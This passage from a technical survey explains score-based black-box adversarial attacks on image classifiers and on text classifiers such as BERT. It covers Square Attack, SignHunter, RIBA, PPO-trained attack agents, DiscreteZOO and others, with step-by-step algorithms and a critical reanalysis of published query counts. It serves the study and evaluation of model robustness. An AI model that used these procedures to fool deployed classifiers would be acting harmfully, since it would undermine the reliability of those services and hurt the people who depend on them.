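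The paper also proves that SignHunter eventually matches a one-step white-box attack that uses the true gradient signs, provided the loss is close to linear. For an Inception-v3 image, this takes at most about a million queries. In practice an attacker can stop much earlier, because some signs matter far more than others. Getting the signs right for the 30% of colour values with the steepest gradients was enough to make networks misclassify about 70% of images.

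*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon et al.) treats choosing signs as choosing a set. The attack divides the image into large blocks, raises the pixel values in a set $S$ of blocks by $\epsilon$, and lowers the rest by $\epsilon$. A local search adds blocks to $S$ or removes them as long as this improves the attack, then divides the blocks into smaller ones and repeats.

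The justification comes from submodular functions, which have diminishing returns. As *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) explains, a function $F$ is submodular if adding an element $e$ to a small set $A$ gains at least as much as adding it to any larger set $B$ that contains $A$:

$$F(A \cup \{e\}) - F(A) \ge F(B \cup \{e\}) - F(B).$$

For submodular functions, greedy methods are guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible value if adding an element never lowers the value, and at least a third of it otherwise. The guarantee is a reason to try greedy methods on a neural network's loss, but it may not hold there because the loss need not be submodular.

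Neither attack requires the loss to have a gradient, because both only compare the losses of complete images. The linear argument only explains why the corners are a good place to look. Each query can also use the full perturbation budget, so any image sent to the model may itself be the adversarial example, whereas the probes that NES sends are too small for that.

### Square Attack

Square Attack also searches the corners, but it changes one random square at a time. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget it works like this:

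1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each of the three colour channels up or down by $\epsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, pick one random sign and set the whole square to the original image plus or minus $\epsilon$.
3. Query the model, and keep the square if the margin loss fell.
4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the attack proceeds.

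Each square initially covers 5% of the image, and this share halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries, then four more times by query 8,000. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the square's side shrinks from 50 pixels to 3. The attack makes large changes early, while the loss is easy to lower, and small ones later. Squares can overlap, so a later one can overwrite an earlier mistake.

An $\ell_2$ ball has no corners, and a larger change in one part of the image leaves less of the budget for the rest. The $\ell_2$ version therefore erases the change in one window and uses the freed budget in another.

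Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. These are the results on Inception-v3, with queries averaged over successes only:

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 | 237 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
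| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |

The figures for Parsimonious come from its own paper. Bandits does better here than in its original evaluation because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed a bug in its code. Square Attack has both the lowest failure rate and the lowest average query counts, so leaving failed attacks out of the averages doesn't explain its lead. Its median on VGG-16 was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images.

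### What the squares and stripes assume

Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced parts of the design one at a time in attacks on a ResNet-50 to find out which ones matter. Every version made the network misclassify every image.

| Shape of the change | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
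| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Random search averaged 401 queries when it proposed changes to scattered pixels, while Bandits averaged 727 on the same network. Proposing squares with one sign per colour took less than a fifth as many queries as scattered pixels. Choosing proposals that suit images and the networks that process them therefore matters more than switching to random search.

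Squares help because a convolutional network first passes small filters over the image. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels fits entirely inside a 6-by-6 square in 16 positions, but inside a 3-by-12 rectangle of the same area in only 10. Scattered pixels rarely fill a filter. Using a single sign per colour helps because the slopes of the loss at neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If all the slopes in a square of side $h$ were equal, a single sign would change the loss about $h$ times as much as independent signs would, because independent changes mostly cancel. Stripes work because convolutional networks are very sensitive to them. They help most on easy images, so they more than halve the median number of queries but lower the mean by only a fifth.

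The same choices can make the attack miss some changes. If the slopes alternate in sign like the colours of a chessboard, any square with an even side and a single sign covers equal numbers of positive and negative slopes, so the effects cancel and the loss stays the same to a first approximation. Andriushchenko and colleagues use an alternating pattern to show that their convergence proof doesn't cover the attack they recommend. The proof does cover squares with independent signs, but those needed about twice as many queries.

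### When local slopes mislead

Random search also has an advantage when a defence makes the gradient uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking. Some models have a loss so flat or irregular near the original image that its slope there is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. One example is a network for MNIST digits trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5. A white-box gradient attack with 100 random restarts reduced its accuracy to 36.0% and Bandits reduced it to 32.4%, but a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

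Avoiding gradients isn't enough, though, since SimBA left the same network with 75.8% accuracy and SignHunter left it with 94.9%. SignHunter always changes every colour value by the same magnitude, which suits an $\ell_2$ budget poorly because concentrating the change in a few places often works better.

### Six attacks inside a diffusion model

In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested six score-based attacks that change an image's latent, the compressed representation that their diffusion model denoises, instead of its pixels. They ran the model's last five steps backwards to turn a photograph into a noisy latent, then denoised it again. Before the first denoising step and after each of the five, one of the attacks changed the latent, using the victim model's scores for the decoded image. The attack could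 use up to 60 or 120 queries at each of these six points, for a maximum of 360 or 720 per image.

The researchers measured the average accuracy of eleven victim models on 1,000 images, which was 89.4% without an attack:

| Attack on the latent | Accuracy, 60 queries per point | Accuracy, 120 queries per point |
|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
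| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

ZOsignSGD resembles NES but compares each random change with the current image instead of with the opposite change, so it tries almost twice as many directions for the same number of queries. The gradient estimators beat Square Attack here, but so did SignHunter, which only accepts or rejects flips. Chen, Cheng and colleagues attribute the better results to changing the whole latent in every query. SimBA changes one coordinate at a time, so with 60 queries it can alter at most 60 of a latent's thousands of coordinates.

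This doesn't overturn the results on pixels. The query limits were much lower than the usual 10,000. Square Attack's squares and stripes suit the first layer of an image classifier, but here the attack changes a latent, which a decoder turns into an image before it reaches the victim. There was also no limit on the final change to the pixels. The researchers judged image quality mainly by FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and can't show that each altered photograph still depicts its original class.

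They also tried two ways of steering the diffusion model itself. The first nudges the denoising towards the victim's second most likely class, using one extra query per step. It lowered ZOsignSGD's figure from 12.1% to 6.1% at its stronger setting, but made the images less natural. The second uses up to 61 extra queries per step to search for a small change to the model's text prompt, with little effect on image quality. At a similar total number of queries, SignHunter, Square Attack and SimBA did better when half the queries were used on the prompt, while NES, ZOsignSGD and Bandits did better when all were used on the latent.

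## What does reinforcement learning add to an attack on images?

An attacker can use reinforcement learning in two ways. In a per-input search such as RIBA, the attacker learns a new policy for each image and discards it once the label flips. A trained attack policy instead learns from attacks on thousands of images, and the attacker then applies it to new ones. Krone and colleagues regard only the per-input search as a typical black-box attack. The query count for a per-input search includes everything the attacker sent to the victim model, whereas the count per attack for a trained policy leaves out the training queries.

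### With one step, a policy gradient is NES

Each RIBA episode has only one step, so there are no later rewards to plan for, and the policy is just a probability distribution over complete perturbations $\delta$. If that distribution is a Gaussian with centre $\mu$ and a fixed spread $\sigma$, the policy gradient for $\mu$ is the NES estimator with the reward in place of the loss. Treating the attacker as an agent therefore doesn't reduce the number of queries by itself, and any reduction has to come from other reinforcement learning techniques.

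RIBA takes its techniques from soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores past experience and learns to predict rewards from it. After trying five random perturbations to get started, it repeats these steps on a CIFAR-10 image:

1. Draw a perturbation $\delta$ from the policy, which has its own centre and spread for each of the 3,072 colour values.
2. Send the victim model the image $x + \epsilon \tanh \delta$, clipped to valid colours. The tanh function squeezes every entry to between −1 and 1, so the change never exceeds the budget. Stop if the label flips.
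3. Store $\delta$ and its reward $r$ in a list of past attempts, the replay buffer.
4. Update the critic 40 times on attempts from the buffer. The critic is a small neural network with one hidden layer of six units, and it learns to predict the reward of a perturbation by reducing the squared error $(Q(\delta) - r)^2$.
5. Update the policy 120 times to increase the reward that the critic predicts.

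The last step takes no queries, because the critic is the attacker's own network and the attacker can calculate its gradient exactly. The policy is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[Q(\mu + \sigma \xi) - \alpha \log \pi(\mu + \sigma \xi)\big],$$

where $\xi$ is standard normal noise. The first term moves the policy towards perturbations that the critic rates highly. The second rewards randomness, with a weight $\alpha$ that the algorithm adjusts itself, so that the policy doesn't settle on one perturbation while the critic is still inaccurate.

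The critic is in effect a surrogate model that the attacker builds from scratch for a single image, using only the scores from queries it has already made. RIBA keeps all of these scores, whereas NES discards its scores after every step. If the reward were linear in the perturbation, 107 scores could give an estimate whose cosine similarity with the true gradient is about $\sqrt{107/3072} = 0.19$, which is enough to get the right sign for about 56% of the colour values.

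### RIBA against random search

Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with SimBA and Square Attack under $\ell_\infty$ budgets, using 9,498 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet. The query figures cover only successful attacks.

| Victim model | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SimBA | 99.8% | 233 | 116 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
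| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

On CIFAR-10, RIBA needed 27% fewer queries on average than Square Attack. Both attacks always succeeded, so failures can't distort the comparison. But the tuning may have favored RIBA, because Krone and colleagues chose all of its settings by attacking a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the same model used in this test, and ran the other attacks with their suggested settings.

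RIBA's settings stayed the same for ImageNet, except for how the attack enlarges its perturbation. It creates a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and scales it up, as ZOO does, so it still adjusts 3,072 values. Square Attack had the lower mean query count on both ImageNet models, but RIBA had the lower median on the vision transformer. Square Attack's median rose from 31 queries on Inception-v3 to 102 on the transformer, while RIBA's rose from 66 to 79. This fits the idea that Square Attack's opening stripes work well against convolutional networks.

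Krone and colleagues argue that RIBA does better than Square Attack on difficult images. For the hardest 5% on Inception-v3, they report an average of 2,069 queries for RIBA and 2,779 for Square Attack. But RIBA failed on eight of the 1,000 images and Square Attack on four. If these averages leave out the failures, as the other averages do, counting each failure as 10,000 queries would raise them to about 3,200 and 3,300. RIBA does seem to catch up with Square Attack on difficult images, but it is clearly ahead only if the failures are left out.

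### Which part of RIBA saves the queries?

Krone and colleagues attribute RIBA's efficiency mainly to the many updates between queries. Their own tests, on 200 CIFAR-10 images with three random seeds, give this only weak support:

| Setting changed | Mean queries |
|---|---|
| None | 107 |
| 20 policy updates per query instead of 120 | 120 |
| Less randomness in the policy | 306 |
| No logarithm in the reward | 579 |

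Cutting the number of policy updates to a sixth added just 13 queries. Removing the logarithm had by far the largest effect, and would make RIBA much worse than Square Attack. The logarithm rescales the loss and is not part of reinforcement learning. Rescaling should affect Square Attack much less, because Square Attack only checks whether the loss fell, while RIBA's critic learns from the size of each reward.

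The randomness setting is a target for the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its perturbations are. The standard target for 3,072 colour values is −3,072, but −3 worked better. If every colour value had the same spread, the standard deviation would be about 0.24 with a target of −3 and about 0.09 with the standard target. The policy therefore does better when it keeps trying substantially different perturbations. Krone and colleagues didn't test RIBA without its critic or replay buffer, so how much each contributes is unknown.

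An attacker can also draw several perturbations before each round of training and send them together. With eight at a time, RIBA needed 24 calls to the victim model instead of 107, and with 64 at a time it needed 13. This helps if each call is slow, but 24 batches of eight contain 192 images, so it costs more if the service charges per image. An NES attacker can also send the 50 or 100 images for one gradient estimate together, although Krone and colleagues describe batching as unique to RIBA.

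### Learning from many images

A trained attack policy has to choose different changes for different images, so it needs a state $s_t$, which describes the image after $t$ changes. It then picks an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ and receives a reward $r_t$. An early change may make later ones more effective, so its own reward is a poor measure of its value. The policy instead learns from the return, which is the sum of all rewards from that step until the episode ends at step $T$:

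$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, set slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% of its value, so training favors policies that use few queries.

REINFORCE runs complete episodes and then updates the policy's parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

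where $\eta$ is a learning rate. This extends the log-derivative identity to many steps. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the victim's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the victim's responses drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$. The attacker therefore still needs only scores.

The baseline $b(s_t)$ is the return that the attacker would normally expect from that state. Suppose two changes lead to returns of 2.0 and 1.8. Without a baseline, REINFORCE pushes up the probability of whichever change it happened to sample, even the worse one. With a baseline of 1.9, it raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. Subtracting the baseline doesn't alter the update on average, because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1:

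$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

It only reduces the noise, much as the mirrored patterns in NES cancel the constant part of the loss.

Each REINFORCE update needs fresh episodes, which is expensive when every step is a query. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes several updates from the same episodes but limits how far they can move the policy. It compares an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that collected the data:

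$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

PPO then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1 - \kappa,\, 1 + \kappa)\, A_t\big)\Big].$$

The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the action turned out than a second network had predicted, and $\kappa$ sets how far the action's probability can move before the objective stops improving. Suppose $\kappa = 0.1$ and the old policy chose an action with probability 0.20. If the action turned out better than predicted, raising its probability improves the objective until the probability reaches 0.22. For an action that turned out worse, the improvement stops once the probability has fallen to 0.18. If an update has instead raised a bad action's probability to 0.26, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so lowering the probability still improves the objective.

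### An agent that changes five colour values at a time

*Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train attack policies for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The state is the current image, its true label and the victim model's outputs. Each action selects five of the image's 3,072 colour values and changes each by at most 0.05. The agent then sends the altered image to the victim model, so each step takes one query.

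Domico and colleagues trained two kinds of agent. One, RL Max Loss, works within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.3, which is only enough to change 36 colour values by 0.05 each. If a change takes the image outside the budget, the attack scales the whole perturbation down. The attack keeps the new image only if the probability of the true label fell, and the reward is the fall in the logarithm of that probability. If that probability starts at 99% and the predicted label flips when it reaches 49%, the rewards add up to about 0.70 before discounting.

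RL Min Norm has no fixed budget. It keeps a change if the fall in the log-probability exceeds the increase in distortion multiplied by a weight $c$. (The paper's reward formula applies $c$ to the log-probability term instead, but in its analysis $c$ weights the distortion.) On SVHN, $c$ was 0.001, so a change that adds 0.1 to the distortion only has to lower the log-probability by more than 0.0001. The reward therefore barely penalizes the agent for large distortions.

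Both agents run a random search in which a policy proposes the changes instead of a fixed rule. Even an untrained agent can succeed, because the attack rejects changes that don't help. Training raised the Max Loss agent's success rate by an average of 8.7% on a vision transformer, 9.3% on a ResNet-50 and 13.2% on a VGG-16. These figures may be percentage points or relative increases, but either way the agent had most of its final success rate before training. Training also reduced its average number of queries by up to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and up to 16.9% on SVHN.

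The researchers then tested the trained agents on images they had not used for training, 5,000 from CIFAR-10 and 13,016 from SVHN. The success rates were close to those on the training images, so the policies had not merely memorised particular pictures. In this table, each attack has its success rate followed by its mean queries over successful attacks:

| Dataset and victim model | RL Max Loss | Square Attack | RL Min Norm | Mean distortion, RL Min Norm |
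|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 59%, 315 | 53%, 335 | 62%, 155 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64%, 259 | 61%, 350 | 55%, 103 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 28%, 332 | 31%, 344 | 17%, 148 | 0.12 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 45%, 285 | 48%, 263 | 53%, 249 | 0.36 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60%, 255 | 48%, 273 | 65%, 186 | 0.42 |
| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 32%, 344 | 29%, 262 | 18%, 192 | 0.18 |

RL Max Loss and Square Attack both had a mean distortion of 0.30 throughout. Domico and colleagues also tested Bandits, which had a lower success rate than Square Attack on all six models and used more queries. The success rates seem to include images that the victim model misclassified without any attack, since the researchers equate the success rate at a budget of zero with the model's error rate. If they counted every attack the same way, this would raise each success rate by two to five percentage points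 without changing the gaps between attacks.

### The headline comparison

Domico and colleagues report that their approach produces up to 17% more adversarial examples with 31% fewer queries. Both figures come from RL Min Norm on the VGG-16 model trained on SVHN, where it succeeded on 65% of images, compared with 48% for Square Attack. But RL Min Norm's mean distortion was also 40% larger, at 0.42 compared with 0.30. An attack that is allowed to change the image more should succeed more often and need fewer queries, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of learning.

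RL Max Loss had the same distortion as Square Attack. On the same model, it succeeded on 60% of images, 12 percentage points more than Square Attack, and used about 7% fewer queries. This was also its best result. Averaged over all six models, its success rate was three percentage points higher than Square Attack's, and it used about six fewer queries per attack. Square Attack succeeded more often on two of the six models and used fewer queries on two, with the SVHN ResNet-50 in both pairs.

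The same caution applies to RL Min Norm's low query counts on the vision transformers. Its average of fewer than 200 queries covers only the 17% or 18% of images where it succeeded, which are probably the easiest ones. This selection may also partly explain its lower distortion on these models.

### When does training pay for itself?

The query counts above leave out the queries used for training. Ma and Feng (2025), in *Query-Efficient Two-Phase Reinforcement Learning Framework for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, give a simple way to include them. If training takes $C$ queries, and each later attack takes $Q_{\text{policy}}$ queries instead of $Q_{\text{baseline}}$, training has paid for itself after

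$$N^* = \frac{C}{Q_{\text{baseline}} - Q_{\text{policy}}}$$

attacks. (Their version also includes the price of a query and the cost of computing.)

RL Max Loss saved the most queries on the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, where it needed 259 and Square Attack needed 350, a difference of 91. If training took a million queries, an attacker would have to run about 11,000 attacks (1,000,000 / 91) to save as many queries as training used. That is more than twice the number of CIFAR-10 images in the test. On the SVHN VGG-16, where the difference was 18 queries, it would take about 56,000 attacks. On the two models where Square Attack used fewer queries, RL Max Loss would never make up for its training queries, although it had a slightly higher success rate on one of them.

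The figure of one million queries is an assumption, because Domico and colleagues don't report the total number of queries. They report 1,200 policy updates but not the number of steps between updates. A million queries would mean about 830 steps per update. Without the actual total, nobody can tell whether their agents save queries overall.

Training looks more worthwhile if the attacker also wants to alter the training images, because every training episode is itself an attack. An attacker could also train on a surrogate model, as Domico and colleagues suggest, and send the victim almost no queries until the policy is ready. They didn't test this, and the fair comparison would then be with the hybrid attacks that also use surrogates. In their experiments, the agents always attacked the model they had trained on. Domico and colleagues expect that a policy could adapt to a new victim with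 some extra training, but they leave that to future work.

### Very low query counts

Two other systems have much larger reported savings. RLAB, described in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025), divides an image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels. For each patch, it measures how much adding noise, or removing earlier noise, changes the probability of the true label, and it ranks the patches by the result. The ranking determines which patches change, so the agent chooses only how many to add noise to, up to eight at a time, and how many to remove noise from.

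Sarkar and colleagues report that RLAB fooled a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet images they tried, with an average of 178 queries. That average can hardly include the queries needed to test each patch, because a 224-by-224 image has 12,544 patches of 2-by-2 pixels, and testing each one once would exceed the usual query limit for a whole attack. Sarkar and colleagues call these tests inexpensive because a graphics processor runs them in parallel. That is a reasonable argument for someone checking their own model, who can also choose the kind of distortion, such as blur or a change in brightness, but an outsider who pays for each image pays the same amount whether or not the tests run in parallel.

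Their figures for rival attacks also look wrong. The 401 queries they list for Square Attack come from the weakened version that changed scattered pixels; the full attack averaged 73. Their figures for SimBA-DCT are the original results for SimBA with single-pixel changes.

QTRL, the system of Ma and Feng, needs even fewer queries, averaging 4.70 and 6.03 against two CIFAR-10 models, with success rates above 99%. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it from them. Each action changes one of these numbers by a fixed amount, which can alter the whole reconstructed image. In the first of two training phases, the agent earns rewards only for fooling the victim model. In the second, it also earns them for keeping the image similar to the original.

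The changes to the images are still large. On CIFAR-10, the average SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images, was about 0.75. An autoencoder blurs fine detail, so some reconstructions might fool the victim model without any attack. Ma and Feng took the results for competing attacks from other papers, and those attacks had different limits on the size of the change. QTRL's low query counts are therefore probably due more to larger changes than to a better search. The counts also exclude queries made during training, and QTRL trained a separate network for each class.

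### Is the policy better than a fixed rule?

An attacker can combine the two uses of reinforcement learning. *Policy-Driven Attack* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a decision-based attack, can train its policy on records of earlier attacks and then adjust it to each new image with one-step REINFORCE. The policy proposes a direction for the next change to the image, and its reward is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of two tests, the second stricter than the first, the resulting image passes.

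*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), another decision-based attack, shows most clearly how much a policy can carry over from earlier images. It starts from an image that the victim model already misclassifies and restores as many colour values as possible to those of the original image while keeping the wrong label. The policy chooses among seven actions rather than picking the values itself. Each action combines a rule for ordering the values with a group size.

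Zhou and colleagues froze the policy at several points during training and tested it on the same 20 CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 2,000 queries per image. Before training, the attack changed a median of 165 colour values. After 40 training images the median fell to 23, and after another 80 it fell only to 21.5. At 2,000 queries per image, training on 40 images takes at most 80,000 queries, far below the million in the example above. Choosing among seven actions is much easier to learn than choosing among thousands of colour values.

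But an untrained network is a poor baseline, because it tends to favour some arbitrary action. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared the learned policy with simpler planners on 100 images. The learned policy beat random choices, and it became much worse when the researchers hid the state of the attack from it, so it had learned to use that information. But it did not clearly beat a planner that always used the same action, which first restores the values whose restoration had worked earlier in the attack. The learned policy left a median of 24.5 values changed and this planner left 25.5, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.85$).

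Domico and colleagues didn't make this comparison. Their agents did better after training than before, but some of that improvement may come from a simple preference, such as for colour values near the middle of the image or for changes of the full 0.05. A random search with the same preference would need no neural network or training queries, so an attacker could use it from the first image.

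## Why are these methods hard to apply to words and codes?

The image attacks described so far all change numbers. ZOO and NES rely on tiny changes, and even Square Attack, which takes large steps, relies on neighbouring pixels having similar slopes. A sentence or a patient's list of diagnoses consists of symbols, which have no values in between, so an attack cannot change them slightly.

### No small steps and nothing in between

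An attacker can replace "cold" with "chilly", but can't move part of the way between the two words to measure the slope of the model's output. Inside the victim model, each word becomes an embedding, a list of numbers, and the output changes smoothly with those numbers. But an attacker who can only send text can only produce the embeddings of actual words.

*Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (Gaiński and Bałazy, 2023) tested an attack that can use the points between words. The attack, Gray MANGO, assumes that the victim accepts a probability distribution in place of each word, so an input can be 70% "cold" and 30% "chilly". The victim averages the embeddings in those proportions, and the attacker can estimate a gradient from random noise, much as NES does. Ordinary text services don't accept such mixtures.

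Even with this advantage, Gray MANGO did poorly against BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. On four of the five tasks, it left BERT with higher accuracy than the best word-replacement attack did. The exception was sorting news articles by topic, where Gray MANGO cut accuracy from 99.6% to 9.7%, while three word-replacement attacks cut it to between 12.6% and 20.1%. But Gray MANGO averaged 3,728 queries per article, compared with 334 to 620 for the others, and its altered articles were much less similar to the originals.

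The attacker also has to turn the mixtures back into words at the end, and this rounding can undo the attack. Gaiński and Bałazy measured this effect with white-box attacks. When they rounded all the words at once, the model was still 43.7% accurate on the news articles. When they rounded one word at a time and readjusted the rest after each, its accuracy was 2.7%. Rounding all the words at once made the attack weaker than plain word replacement, even though it used exact gradients.

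Symbols also have no natural distance. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* that the values of a categorical feature have no inherent order. The diagnosis code 724.2 means lower back pain and 496 means chronic airway obstruction, but the difference between the two numbers is meaningless. Attackers can measure distances between words in an embedding, but Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that synonyms may lie far apart there. A gradient describes the model's behavior only near the original word, so it can give a wrong estimate of the effect of substituting a distant synonym.

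Their experiments on a convolutional text classifier support this. An attack that used the exact gradient to choose the replacements, and could change up to 20% of the words, had a success rate of 12.8% on news articles, 3.4% on emails and 9.1% on reviews. An attack that tried actual replacements one at a time reached 28.4%, 24.9% and 45.0%. The gradient still worked well for choosing which words to replace. An attack that picked the five words with the steepest gradients and then tested combinations of their substitutes did best, at 45.4%, 45.3% and 55.9%.

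### Counting the combinations

Without slopes to follow, an attacker might try every possible change. MedAttacker, an attack on patient records by Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MedAttacker*, gives an idea of the numbers. In its main test it can change up to five codes in 20 hospital visits, with at most ten substitutes for each code. One of the datasets averages 4.24 codes per visit, or about 85 codes in 20 visits. The number of ways to change exactly five of them is

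$$\binom{85}{5} \times 10^5 = 32{,}801{,}517 \times 100{,}000 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{12}.$$

At a thousand queries per second, testing all 3.3 trillion combinations would take just over a century.

The search is hard partly because of the size of the search space, and partly because changes to a record affect one another. Size alone doesn't rule out random search, which works on images far larger than 14 pixels. An image of 14 pixels has 42 colour values, and the box of allowed changes around it already has more corners than there are candidates in this search space. If the changes to a record didn't affect one another, 850 queries would be enough, because the attacker could test each substitute for each code on its own, keep the best substitute for every code, and combine the five best changes.

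Unfortunately for the attacker, changes do affect one another. Suppose a film review calls the plot "clever" and the acting "superb", and adds that the reviewer "laughed". The attacker may replace two words, and the victim's score for "positive" falls as follows:

| Words replaced | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| clever | 0.02 |
| superb | 0.03 |
| laughed | 0.10 |
| clever and laughed | 0.12 |
| superb and laughed | 0.13 |
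| clever and superb | 0.40 |

Either word of praise is enough to keep the model confident, so replacing only one has little effect. A greedy attack makes the best single change, keeps it, and then looks for the next. Here it replaces "laughed" and then "superb", which lowers the model's confidence by 0.13, and misses the pair that would have lowered it by 0.40.

In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) criticise most existing attacks on text for locking in each replacement, which rules out some combinations early. Their attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels, can return to words it has already replaced, and it favours positions where changes have often flipped the label.

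Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all inputs, and probably none exists. This result concerns the worst case, and a greedy attack may still do well on typical inputs. On the patient record, a greedy attack would need 850 queries for the first change, 840 for the second and so on, for a total of 4,150 over five changes.

### DiscreteZOO: slopes towards neighbouring words

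Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, set out to bring ZOO's gradient estimates to text. The attacker can't see the victim's embedding, so their attack, DiscreteZOO, uses a public one as a surrogate and assumes that the two are smoothly related. It works like this:

1. Rank the words in the text by how much the score changes when a placeholder replaces each one.
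2. Take the highest-ranked word $t$ and sample some of its neighbours in the surrogate embedding. Put each neighbour into the text and query the model. If the label flips, stop.
3. Otherwise, combine the results into a direction and move the word's embedding $e_t$ along it.
4. Snap to the nearest actual word, as measured by the angle between embeddings. Query the model again, and keep the new word unless it made the loss worse.
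5. Go on to the next word in the ranking.

With $n$ sampled neighbours, the move in step 3 is

$$e_{\text{new}} = e_t - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{L(k) - L(t)}{\|e_k - e_t\|} \cdot \frac{e_k - e_t}{\|e_k - e_t\|},$$

where $L(k)$ is the loss with neighbour $k$ in the text and $\lambda$ is a step size. The first fraction is a slope and the second is a direction of length 1. If a neighbour at distance 0.4 lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.42, its slope is −0.2, so the embedding moves towards it. If another at distance 0.5 raises the loss to 0.55, its slope is 0.1, and the embedding moves away from it half as strongly.

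ZOO makes the same calculation, but it can shrink its step until the slope is accurate, whereas DiscreteZOO has to measure all the way to the next word, however far away that is. The resulting direction is also useful only if it leads to a word that the attack hasn't tried.

Berger and colleagues attacked BERT models on two tasks: classifying reviews as positive or negative (Movie Reviews), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). Under strict constraints, a substitute needed the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.9, and a similarity score for the whole text also had to reach 0.9. Relaxed constraints lowered both thresholds to 0.7. Without constraints, an attack could use any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours.

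These are the results on Movie Reviews, with each success rate followed by the average number of queries. The paper doesn't give the number of reviews or specify whether the query averages include failed attacks.

| Attack | Strict | Relaxed | No constraints | Words changed, no constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8%, 175 | 90.2%, 933 | 100%, 2,504 | 8.9% |
| Greedy | 20.6%, 35 | 84.6%, 209 | 100%, 1,112 | 9.2% |
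| Word ranking | 17.8%, 30 | 78.2%, 67 | 99.6%, 154 | 16.6% |
| DiscreteZOO | 20.4%, 33 | 60.5%, 66 | 97.9%, 119 | 17.8% |
| Repeated random sampling | 17.3%, 15 | 63.9%, 18 | 98.7%, 16 | 37.5% |
| Farthest allowed neighbour | 12.3%, 5 | 36.1%, 8 | 78.3%, 11 | 27.1% |

Beam search works like greedy search but keeps the eight best altered texts at each step, so it can recover from a poor first choice. Repeated random sampling goes through the text repeatedly, tries one random substitute at a time, and keeps those that don't make the loss worse.

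### Is search unnecessary?

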